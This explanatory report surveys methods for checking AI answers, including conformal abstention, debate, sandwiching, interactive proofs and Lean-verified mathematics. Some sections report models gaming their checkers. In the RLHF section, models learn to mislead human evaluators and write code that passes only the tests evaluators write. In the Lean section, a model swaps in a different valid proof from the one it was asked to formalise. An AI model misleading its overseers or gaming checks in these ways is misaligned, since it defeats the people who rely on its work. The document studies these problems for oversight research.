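Checked answers can also help users decide which of the model's other answers to keep. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) have the model answer each question several times and return "I don't know" if too few of the answers agree. They set the required level of agreement using questions whose correct answers are known.

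Suppose the firm wants at most 10 percent of new questions to get a wrong answer. A lawyer supplies correct answers to 99 random questions, and the model answers each of them ten times (all numbers invented):

| Answers out of ten that must agree | Questions answered | Answered wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 85 | 19 |
| 7 | 60 | 9 |
| 9 | 35 | 4 |

The rule is to pick the lowest threshold for which

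(number answered wrongly + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*,

where *α* is the permitted rate and *n* is the number of checked questions. A threshold of 7 gives 10/100, which just meets the target. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next question goes wrong. It also means that a target of 1 percent requires at least 99 checked questions, even if the model gets none of them wrong.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it limits the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, counting unanswered questions as harmless. In the example, 9 of the 60 answers given are wrong, an error rate of 15 percent. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that users care more about the error rate among answers given, and they derive a guarantee for it. On six datasets, an average of 75 percent of the answers their method let through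 were correct. However, their best results used the model's internal activity, which a black-box API doesn't provide.

The guarantee holds even for mistakes that the model repeats every time, because those mistakes also appear in the checked answers. However, the guarantee can become useless. If the model confidently gives wrong answers to 15 percent of the questions, only a threshold that discards every answer will meet a 10 percent error target.

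New questions must also resemble the checked ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested a related guarantee for the claims within an answer. With one of the models used to score claims, the guarantee frequently failed on all three datasets when the checked examples came from a different source. A guarantee can also fail on similar questions if the system changes. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports that, across eight small models, changing the temperature or the numerical precision of the weights could undermine the guarantee. A provider can change the precision without telling API users, so the firm would need to check a fresh sample from time to time.

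### When the experts don't know either

All of these methods treat the expert's answer as correct. Suppose a model is right on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions and the lawyer checking it is right on 90 percent. If they never get the same question wrong, they agree 70 percent of the time. If the lawyer is wrong only on questions the model also gets wrong, they agree 90 percent of the time. The model's measured accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 70 to 90 percent, and checking more answers wouldn't narrow that range. Shared errors are the worse problem because they make the model look more accurate than it is.

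Two competent lawyers may give opposite answers on an unsettled point of law, so the sample measures how often the model agrees with whichever lawyer the firm hired. The firm could restrict the check to clauses on which courts have already ruled, but disputes that reach a judgment are unlikely to be typical, and the rulings may have been in the model's training data. The questions in the exam that Nie and colleagues used are also not a random sample of unanswered questions. For an open conjecture, no one can supply even one *y* for the formulas.

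## People judging answers they could not have produced

Even when no expert knows the correct answer, someone has to decide whether to act on a model's answer. Most experiments on how well people do this use questions with known answers and hide those answers from the judge so that researchers can score the decisions.

### Checking without help

Most people say they check what a model tells them, but far fewer describe a check that could catch a plausible mistake. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy percent thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. The researchers then used an open question to ask whether, why and how respondents check its output. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75 percent said they check at least sometimes, but only 25 percent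 mentioned comparing the output with another source.

Some people may have compared sources without saying so, but Owens and colleagues found a similarly low rate of independent checking among Reddit users with legal problems. Eleven percent of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they check when an answer looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who check only when something looks suspicious won't check when the errors are hard to spot.

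### When training rewards approval

Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of answers, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then train the language model to give answers that score well. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to spot. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the stories, 35 evaluators could consult the text and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

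Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The evaluators accepted many more wrong answers:

| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, reward model based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
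| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These percentages are values of *f* in the validator formula, with a person as the validator. In the first row, the evaluators' verdicts after training were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The programming task suggests how this happens. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. After training, some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, and its code was harder to read.

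Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenge the story results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that it cut stories of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500 during training. In roughly 87 percent of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the answer from what was left. The reward model received none of the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason first, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent.

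The rerun covered only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluation. In the original experiment, evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, but a model that can't find the right answer has little to learn except how to sound right. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary training makes models mislead people. The programming setup had a milder form of the problem because about a third of its prompts were cut short.

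Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and other evidence supports this. In an experiment described in *RLHS* (2025), people used models to make shopping decisions, and their satisfaction with the model trained on immediate feedback dropped sharply once they saw how their choices had turned out. Any rating the business owner gave the legal advice would also come before its results were known.

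### Practising on questions that experts can answer

Sandwiching tests ways of helping non-experts before anyone relies on that help. Researchers choose questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't. The non-experts work with a model, without expert help, and try to reach the judgement that experts would give. The researchers use the experts' answers only for scoring. The method is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) credits the idea to a 2021 essay by Ajeya Cotra.

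Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried the simplest version, in which people chatted with an unreliable model and then answered questions. The participants did substantially better than the model alone and better than they had done unaided. Beating the model matters more, because participants who accepted all its answers would only have matched it, and to do better they had to correct more errors than they introduced.

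The result may not carry over to stronger models, whose remaining errors are probably harder to notice. It also can't be confirmed on questions the experts can't answer either. Still, the firm with 5,000 contracts could run a small version of the test by giving its manager and a model fifty clauses that a lawyer has already ruled on, hiding the rulings, and counting how many of the model's right and wrong answers the manager accepts. This would show whether the manager's review adds anything to the model's answers.

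### Debate and consultancy

In a debate, two models or people argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions.

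The best-known experiments use a long story that the arguers can read and the judge can't:

1. The judge sees a question about the story and two possible answers, one of them correct.
2. In a debate, the experimenters assign one answer to each debater. In consultancy, they assign the adviser the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.
3. The debaters argue over several rounds, quoting the story and replying to each other. The adviser makes a case and answers the judge's questions.
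4. The judge picks an answer, which the experimenters compare with the correct one.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, found that judges were right 84 percent of the time after debates between people and 74 percent after consultancy, in which one person argues without an opponent. Judges were still wrong in 12 percent of the debate verdicts they gave with at least 95 percent confidence. When models did the arguing, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right 78 percent of the time after debate and 80 percent after consultancy. The models of the time were much worse than people at arguing for a wrong answer, so judges had less need for an opponent to expose it.

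In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid the story from the judges, and had stronger models debate in front of weaker models and people. Debate helped both kinds of judge, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used only models as judges and added mathematics, coding and logic problems. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, on every task when the adviser's side was assigned at random. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was often no better than letting the judge answer alone.

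The random assignment makes consultancy look worse than ordinary use of a model, because a judge who always trusts an adviser with a random side will be right half the time. If a model instead argues for the answer it finds most likely and is right 90 percent of the time, so is a user who always trusts it. A debate that leaves judges 84 percent accurate would then do worse than simply trusting the model. Debate is more useful on questions the model often gets wrong, or when there is reason to suspect that it is misleading the user.

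### Debates without a hidden passage

Two newer experiments with human judges used real-world topics instead of a story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge statements about ten scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three short turns for each. The judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after the debate.

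| Judge accuracy | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 claims | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments and consultancy didn't. The 16-point gain in the second row is statistically significant, but it looks large partly because the debate group started so low. The percentages imply that 38 of 92 people were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. If some of them were guessing and guessed again, the group would have drifted up towards 50 percent anyway. The final scores of the debate and consultancy groups differ by 9 points, which could easily be chance with groups of this size. The debate group's final accuracy of 57.6 percent is also not much better than the 50 percent expected from guessing between two statements.

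Carro and colleagues found two ways to get more accurate answers from the same judges. The first was to rely on confident judgements. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, people who were at least 85 percent confident after the debate were right 75 percent of the time, though only 28 percent of judgements were that confident. The second was to weight votes by confidence, which led groups of judges to choose correctly 65 percent of the time after the debate, compared with 46 percent before it. Discussion among the judges added nothing to the benefit of the debate. Debate helped language models less when they acted as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

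The large gains in the story experiments may not carry over to judges who lack expertise. A judge who hasn't read the story is missing facts, which a debater can supply. If the question is whether a character left before midnight, the right sentence settles it, and anyone who can read will understand it. The business owner, however, can read the statute and still not know what it means for the contract. Suppose one model quotes a provision that voids unfair caps, and another replies that courts don't apply it between businesses. Both models could be quoting genuine sources, and the owner would still have no way to tell which argument a court would accept.

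In tests on code and logic problems with model judges, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Carro and colleagues suspect that the gap in ability can also be too wide, because a very weak judge can't evaluate the arguments.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that models work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can check, instead of each trying to win. The owner could try this by showing two models each other's answers and asking what single fact or ruling would settle the matter. If the dispute depends on whether a court decision they name involved two businesses, the owner can look that up. If it depends on how a judge would weigh several factors, the owner has at least learned that the question needs a lawyer.

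### Critiques and solutions written for checking

A critique points to a possible flaw and leaves the judgment to the reader. Confirming a flaw is often easier than finding one. Saunders and colleagues showed in 2022 that model-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Wen and colleagues note that this experiment included subtle, misleading errors, which most studies of AI assistance leave out.

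The main objection to critiques is that they are also model output, and the reader may be no better at judging them than the original answer. Si and colleagues (2024) found a related problem in fact-checking, where a model's explanations made people faster but also led them to accept convincingly wrong answers. A critique is safest when it includes something the reader can look up. In a critique of a legal answer, for example, the reader could check that "the second case was overturned in 2019" but not that "the analysis of unconscionability is weak."

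Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In a prover-verifier game, a prover model writes solutions and a weaker verifier model judges them. The prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, which encourages steps that a weaker reader can follow. Some versions also train a prover to write wrong solutions that the verifier will accept, so that the verifier learns to reject them. Kirchner and colleagues reported in 2024 that this kind of training also made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure.

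That result matters because the benefit carried over to people even though the training used a model as the reader. But the training needs problems with known answers. On problems outside the training set, a style that makes correct solutions easy to follow may also make wrong ones more convincing. A verifier that does well on average can also consistently miss certain kinds of errors, which the prover will learn to exploit.

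### A conversation as an interactive proof

All these methods leave the final judgement to the reader's impression of the arguments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a stricter method, in which the model's claim stays fixed while the user asks for details and checks them, and one failed check ends the review. Explanations can guide the user's questions, but only passed checks count towards acceptance, and a check counts only if it has a known maximum chance of passing a false claim.

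If checks are independent and each passes a false claim with probability at most *q*, a false claim passes all *n* checks with probability at most *q*ⁿ. For Freivalds' test, *q* is 1/2, so a wrong matrix product passes five trials with probability at most 1/32, or about 3 percent.

People also make mistakes while checking. If the user carries out each check correctly with probability at least *c*, the chance that a false claim passes one check rises to at most

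1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

This allows for the worst case, in which every botched check passes the false claim. A botched check can also fail a true claim, so longer reviews reject more correct answers. With *q* = 1/2:

| Number of checks | False claim passes them all, perfect checker | False claim passes them all, checker right 90% of the time | True claim passes them all, checker right 90% of the time |
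| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | at most 50% | at most 55% | at least 90% |
| 3 | at most 13% | at most 17% | at least 73% |
| 5 | at most 3% | at most 5% | at least 59% |
| 7 | at most 1% | at most 2% | at least 48% |

The last column assumes that the model always supplies what the user asks for. A careless checker can't make up for mistakes by doing more checks, because correct answers start to fail the checks too.

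The number of checks needed also depends on how many faults a wrong answer must contain. In one of the paper's examples, a model has labelled a conference schedule free of conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, and checks requirements drawn at random. If the schedule breaks only one of 100 requirements, a single draw misses it 99 percent of the time. Reducing the risk of missing it to below 5 percent takes 299 draws, even with a perfect checker. Checking each requirement once takes only 100 checks and leaves no doubt, so random checking is a waste of time here. If a faulty schedule had to break at least 20 of the requirements, 14 draws would be enough.

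### Whether the checks have to be independent

Multiplying the probabilities is a mistake if the checks share a weakness. Suppose half of a model's false claims rest on a repealed rule that also appears in every reference the user consults, so they pass every check, while the other half fail every check. Each check alone passes 50 percent of false claims (*q* = 1/2). Five checks together also pass 50 percent, but would pass only about 3 percent if they were independent.

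Full independence isn't necessary, however. The chance of passing two checks is the chance of passing the first times the chance of passing the second *given that the claim passed the first*. So the product is valid if each bound still holds after everything that has happened earlier in the conversation:

P(a false claim passes all *n* checks) ≤ *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.

In the example of the repealed rule, a false claim that has passed one check will certainly pass the next, so the second bound is 1 and the extra checks add nothing. Freivalds' test meets the condition because the user draws new random numbers each time, so earlier answers can't help a wrong matrix pass. Bounds on the user's own mistakes must also hold at every check, so a user who is right 90 percent of the time on average, but much less often after an hour of checking, doesn't meet a 90 percent bound.

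This condition rules out most of the checks the business owner can do. Confirming that a cited case exists does not count as evidence under the strict rule, because an answer with a false legal conclusion can always cite real cases. The method suits answers that can be checked against a complete list of requirements, against exact records, or with a randomised test.

Nobody has yet tested whether people can carry out such reviews reliably, but an older experiment gives some reason for doubt. Saunders and colleagues (2020) split arguments into steps and showed each judge only one step. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined result was unreliable.

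The paper's simulations use a second model as the checker and no fixed checks, so they test ordinary questioning and not the mathematical guarantee. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 and accepted 67 percent of its correct first answers unchanged and 15 percent of the wrong ones. On the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25 percent of the correct answers and 32 percent of the wrong ones. Persistent questioning can therefore validate answers fairly well on one set of questions and be useless on another, and a user without the answers wouldn't know which case applied.

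### Testing whether anyone understands the work

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code, and the people who approve that code may no longer understand it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing people's understanding of such work. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the team responsible for it at short notice.

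The meeting resembles a thesis defence. Team members explain the design, their choices and the results without using AI to produce the answers. Between them, they must be able to explain every important part of the work, but not why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can. If they fail, the laboratory must stop releasing anything that depends on the work until they can explain it.

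Auditors can't question everyone about everything, so they sample, and the arithmetic is the same as for a lawyer checking random contracts. If a quarter of the laboratory's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 percent would fail, auditors need 90 audits for the same chance.

Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs that people are already paying less attention to each change. They analysed code changes in about 2,100 public repositories, most of them AI developers'. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from a typical regular contributor nearly tripled, while reviewers' comments per line fell by more than half, whether or not the change had detectable AI involvement. Comments are only a rough measure of understanding, because a reviewer may read carefully and have nothing to say. But to keep up,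 people would have had to read almost three times as much code, and it seems unlikely that many did.

No laboratory has piloted the audits. Auditors who depend on a laboratory for income or access may be reluctant to fail it, and competition gives laboratories a reason to weaken the standard. Bodkin and colleagues suggest outside oversight of the auditors and, ideally, a legal requirement that applies to every competitor.

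Passing also wouldn't show that the work is correct. A team can thoroughly understand an experiment designed by a model and still accept a false assumption behind it, and the auditor may accept it too. The mathematicians who accepted Kempe's flawed proof could presumably have explained every step.

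## Proofs and discoveries that were new to everyone

Kempe's flawed proof lasted eleven years because readers had to notice the flaw. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof mechanically, would have stopped Kempe at the faulty step. Such programs matter more now that AI systems prove theorems nobody had proved before, because no expert has an answer to compare the proof with.

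### How a proof assistant checks a proof

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta used the proof assistant Lean for the work described here. A Lean file contains the statement of a theorem and its proof. Lean turns the proof into a long record of which rule applies at each step, and a small program called the kernel checks the record. A typical step combines a proof of "if A, then B" with a proof of A to get B, and the kernel checks that both proofs use exactly the same A. If the first proof needs *x* to be greater than 0 and the second shows only that *x* is at least 0, the kernel rejects the combined proof. The kernel also checks that the last step arrives at the stated theorem.

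Lecture notes from MIT describe the kernel as the only part anyone has to trust. A mistake outside the kernel can make a true theorem fail but can't make a false one pass, so it doesn't matter how a language model found the proof. A formal proof is therefore a certificate, though it can be very long.

The kernel can have a bug that makes it accept a false statement. Lean had such a bug, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's guide to judging such proofs. Users can reduce this risk by also checking the proof with a second kernel that other people wrote. Lean (2026) lists several.

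An author can also cheat to get a proof accepted. Lean lets authors mark a gap with the word "sorry" and fill it later. It also lets them add axioms, which are assumptions that need no proof, so an author could simply assume the theorem. Comparator, a tool on Lean's package site, guards against this by comparing the solution with a statement kept in a separate file and allowing only axioms from a fixed list.

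### A valid proof of the wrong statement

None of this shows that the formal statement means what the author claims. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, November 2026) distinguishes three things in any such check: the claim, the artefact that the software actually examines, and the verdict.

| Field | Claim | Artefact | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | A theorem in ordinary language | A statement and proof in Lean | Proof accepted |
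| Statistics | A drug lowers blood pressure in adults | A script that runs a test on a data file | *p* < 0.05 |

Good software makes the verdict on an artefact reliable, but it doesn't ensure that the artefact correctly represents the claim. If a script leaves out a third of the patients, the *p*-value can be correct for the remaining data and still not support the claim.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows how this happens in Lean with a toy example, simplified here. Let *n* be the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, and let *r* = 1/(*n* + 1). Then (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

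Natural numbers in Lean include 0, so every natural number is the sum of two natural numbers, itself and 0. This means no such *n* exists, which leaves *r* undefined and the claim meaningless. But a translator can define *n* with a Lean function that returns the smallest member of a set, or 0 if the set is empty. Then *n* is 0, *r* is 1, and Lean accepts the theorem.

A mistranslation is easier to catch when it makes the statement false, because a false statement can't be proved. For example, the post on Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero, which is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A successful proof therefore rules out statements that are accidentally false, but it doesn't rule out statements that are empty or too weak.

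The formal statement can also be right while the written proof is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, but it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², so anyone who assumed that Lean had checked the written argument would have been misled.

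They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem requires five, so the Lean theorem is weaker. The Lean proof still establishes the main theorem, because it doesn't depend on the paper's version of the estimate. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's estimate elsewhere can rely only on the written argument.

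### Errors in 26 translated textbooks

In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) used thousands of model agents to translate 26 textbooks into Lean. The resulting library, which Meta released in May 2026, has over 45,000 definitions and theorems in about 500,000 lines of code.

Bastounis and colleagues report that Lean users soon objected. Jack McCarthy examined one book in which, by the project's count, 56 percent of the target statements had been formalised, and he couldn't find one formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in the algebraic geometry book, the system had proved only the results already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check. These made up about 60 percent of the book, and the system had failed on the rest.

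These complaints are about particular books. Nobody seems to have checked a random sample of the whole library, so its overall error rate is unknown. The project did check what the code means as well as whether Lean accepts it, but other models did most of that checking, and they missed errors that a human expert found quickly.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced code that compiled for 87.2 percent of the statements. Two models then compared each translation with the original, and both accepted the translation for only 57.7 percent of the statements. Human reviewers confirmed that 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points of difference were real translation errors. The agent could read Lean's error messages and try again, which contributed to the gap.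 Retrying raised the share that compiled, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that failed the comparison with the original.

Newer models make far fewer of these errors. GPT-5.2 judged the translations and accepted 83 percent of those by GPT-6 Astra and the same share of those by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21 percent of its own single attempts. Two reviewers then looked more closely at the newer models' 54 rejected translations and classed only 4 as real errors, though one reviewer was Claude Opus 5.5, which was partly judging its own work.

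In one random sample, a human expert confirmed 67 of the 70 translations that both AI judges had accepted, so agreement between the judges was good evidence of a faithful translation there. The sample came from textbook statements, which are unusually easy to judge because they are short and use standard definitions. Still, Eigner and colleagues' claim that agreement between AI systems is never evidence of a faithful translation, because two systems can misread a claim in the same way, seems too strong.

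Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a definition refers to anything, as in the toy example with *n*, so a perfectly reliable translator is impossible. But like the theory behind P versus NP, this result concerns the hardest cases, where human translators get stuck too. It gives little indication of how often a good model would mistranslate an ordinary theorem.

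### Statements too long to read

In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics papers at once, and about 290 of the results came with Lean code. According to the post on Xena, the code for about 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that it covered the conjecture itself.

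A Lean expert can usually spot such a mismatch by reading the statement, but some statements are very long. A proposed formalisation of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib just to state the conjecture. The AI company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to understand the theorem's statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and the post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

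In this case the proof is evidence that the definitions are right. According to the theorem, every building block is on the list, so if a definition described the wrong object, the right one would be missing, and the theorem would be false and have no valid proof. However, this protects only against definitions that are too narrow. A definition accidentally broad enough to match every group would make the theorem trivial to prove.

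Users may lack the computing resources to repeat even the kernel's check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Anthropic asked a mathematician to examine it, and he or she ran out of memory trying to compile it. The check succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Yang-Mills theory

Yang-Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have used it successfully for decades, but their calculations rely on approximations, such as replacing space and time with a grid of points. Nobody had proved that a well-defined theory remains when the grid spacing shrinks to zero. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that one does remain in four dimensions (three of space and one of time), for the pure theory without matter.

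OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five outside experts, Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, instead of publishing the proof at once. *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (字母榜, 2026), a Chinese press report, describes the tasks of such groups as understanding and verifying the proof, explaining it, checking which earlier work it uses, and deciding how to publish it.

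Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question for them was whether the theorem proved was the one OpenAI had announced. In early November, they were comparing the Lean definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the written one.

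This turned out to be necessary, because OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang-Mills theory. For example, if a theorem requires only some quantum theory with the right symmetries, a theory whose particles never interact might satisfy it, and the kernel would still accept the proof. The committee wrote stronger tests and accepted the result after the submission passed them. It helped that one member had co-written the description of the problem, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* (Jaffe and Witten), and could compare the artefact with the claim they had helped to define.

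The committee also concluded that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. The kernel can't detect this, because the validity of a formal proof doesn't depend on who had the idea.

Many mathematicians objected that the committee was withholding the proof while it worked. The written version alone runs to 1,147 pages (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*), and outsiders could have started reading it. The committee replied that a short, fixed delay lets readers receive a proof together with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. The weak first theorem supports that argument, although outside readers might have noticed the weakness too. The committee eventually decided that a group shouldn't set its own policy on delays. On 25 November it released the rest of OpenAI's material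 unassessed, so its acceptance covers only the first submission.

It also doesn't cover the mass gap. A theory has a mass gap if its lightest possible particle has a mass above some fixed positive amount. Physicists expect this of Yang-Mills theory even though the force carriers it starts from have no mass. The million-dollar prize problem requires a proof of both existence and the mass gap, and the mass gap was still unproved in late November.

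### Unique Games and 3SUM

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, from 6 October 2026, also came with a Lean version, but its statement is much easier to check. A unique game is a puzzle in which every item needs a colour and every rule links two items, so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, you can easily find a solution by trying each colour for one item and following the rules from there. The conjecture, now a theorem, says that when the rules can't all hold, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to tell puzzles where almost all the rules can hold from puzzles where almost none can.

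To compare that statement with its Lean version, a specialist has to check the definitions of a puzzle, a share of rules and a polynomial-time computation. This is far less work than checking the definition of a quantum field theory. People have also studied the argument. In *The Mathocalypse*, a blog post from October 2026, Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

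The 3SUM result gained much of its credibility when people rewrote its proof. The problem is to determine whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. The familiar method takes about *n*² steps, and much theoretical work relied on the assumption that no method could lower the exponent. An internal Anthropic model found a proof that the exponent can be lowered. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, published in October 2026, lowering the exponent to 1.9992. The paper also refutes a similar assumption about finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network.

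Timing a program could not have confirmed this. For a billion numbers, *n*² is only about 1.7 percent larger than *n*^1.9992, and ordinary differences between programs would hide a saving that small, so the evidence has to come from the argument. Simplifying a proof requires reading it closely enough to see which parts are unnecessary, and strengthening it requires understanding what limits the result, so a specialist doing either has many chances to notice a gap. Rewriting is less reliable than a kernel at catching a subtle false step, but the specialists also confirm what the theorem says and produce a version that others can follow.

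### Whether the result is new

A correct proof may already have been published. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. His site marked a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. Weil deleted the post.

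The answers were correct, so they would have passed any check of correctness. Finding them was also useful, since the papers were obscure enough for a specialist to have missed them. The mistake was to read "open" on a list as "unsolved by anyone". Some of the 500 unanswered questions that Nie and colleagues collected may likewise have been answered already.

Novelty is hard to confirm because a search can miss earlier work. Older papers often state a result in different terms or prove it as a step towards something else. A model may also reproduce a solution from its training data without citing it, so asking the model where its idea came from is not a reliable check. The best available check is probably to have several specialists and a model with search look for the central idea as well as the theorem itself.

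### First Proof

Researchers can reduce this problem by using questions whose answers they know but haven't published. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, did this in an exercise called *First Proof*. They released ten questions from their own research, in fields such as topology, algebra and numerical computation. They had already proved every answer in about five pages or less, and had posted the proofs only in encrypted form. They released the decryption key about a week later.

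The answers weren't in any paper a model could have copied, and each question had an expert who could recognise a correct proof. Encrypting the answers beforehand also meant nobody could suspect the organisers of adjusting them after seeing the models' output.

In the organisers' own tests, the best publicly available models gave correct proofs for two of the ten questions, but a very similar proof for one of the two turned out to exist already. The organisers also found that an archived copy of Hairer's website contained a sketch of the answer to another question, though the models still failed to solve it. Even mathematicians who try to choose unpublished answers can therefore miss what is already public.

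OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the questions and, after consulting experts, initially thought that six of its ten proofs were probably correct. It withdrew one of the six after the organisers released their answers and comments. Experts who don't have the answer can therefore miss an error in a plausible research-level proof.

The results are out of date as a measure of ability because models have improved greatly since February. Ten questions with short proofs are also a small and selective sample. The design is still useful because it lets researchers measure how often a system's new proofs are right before they rely on it for questions nobody has answered. But each question can be used only once, and a mathematician has to keep a finished result private to supply it.

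### Correct proofs that nobody has digested

In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians want. A famous conjecture is valuable partly because people expect that settling it will require new ideas, which then help with other questions. If companies compete to settle conjectures as a benchmark, they can collect the answers without anyone learning the ideas.

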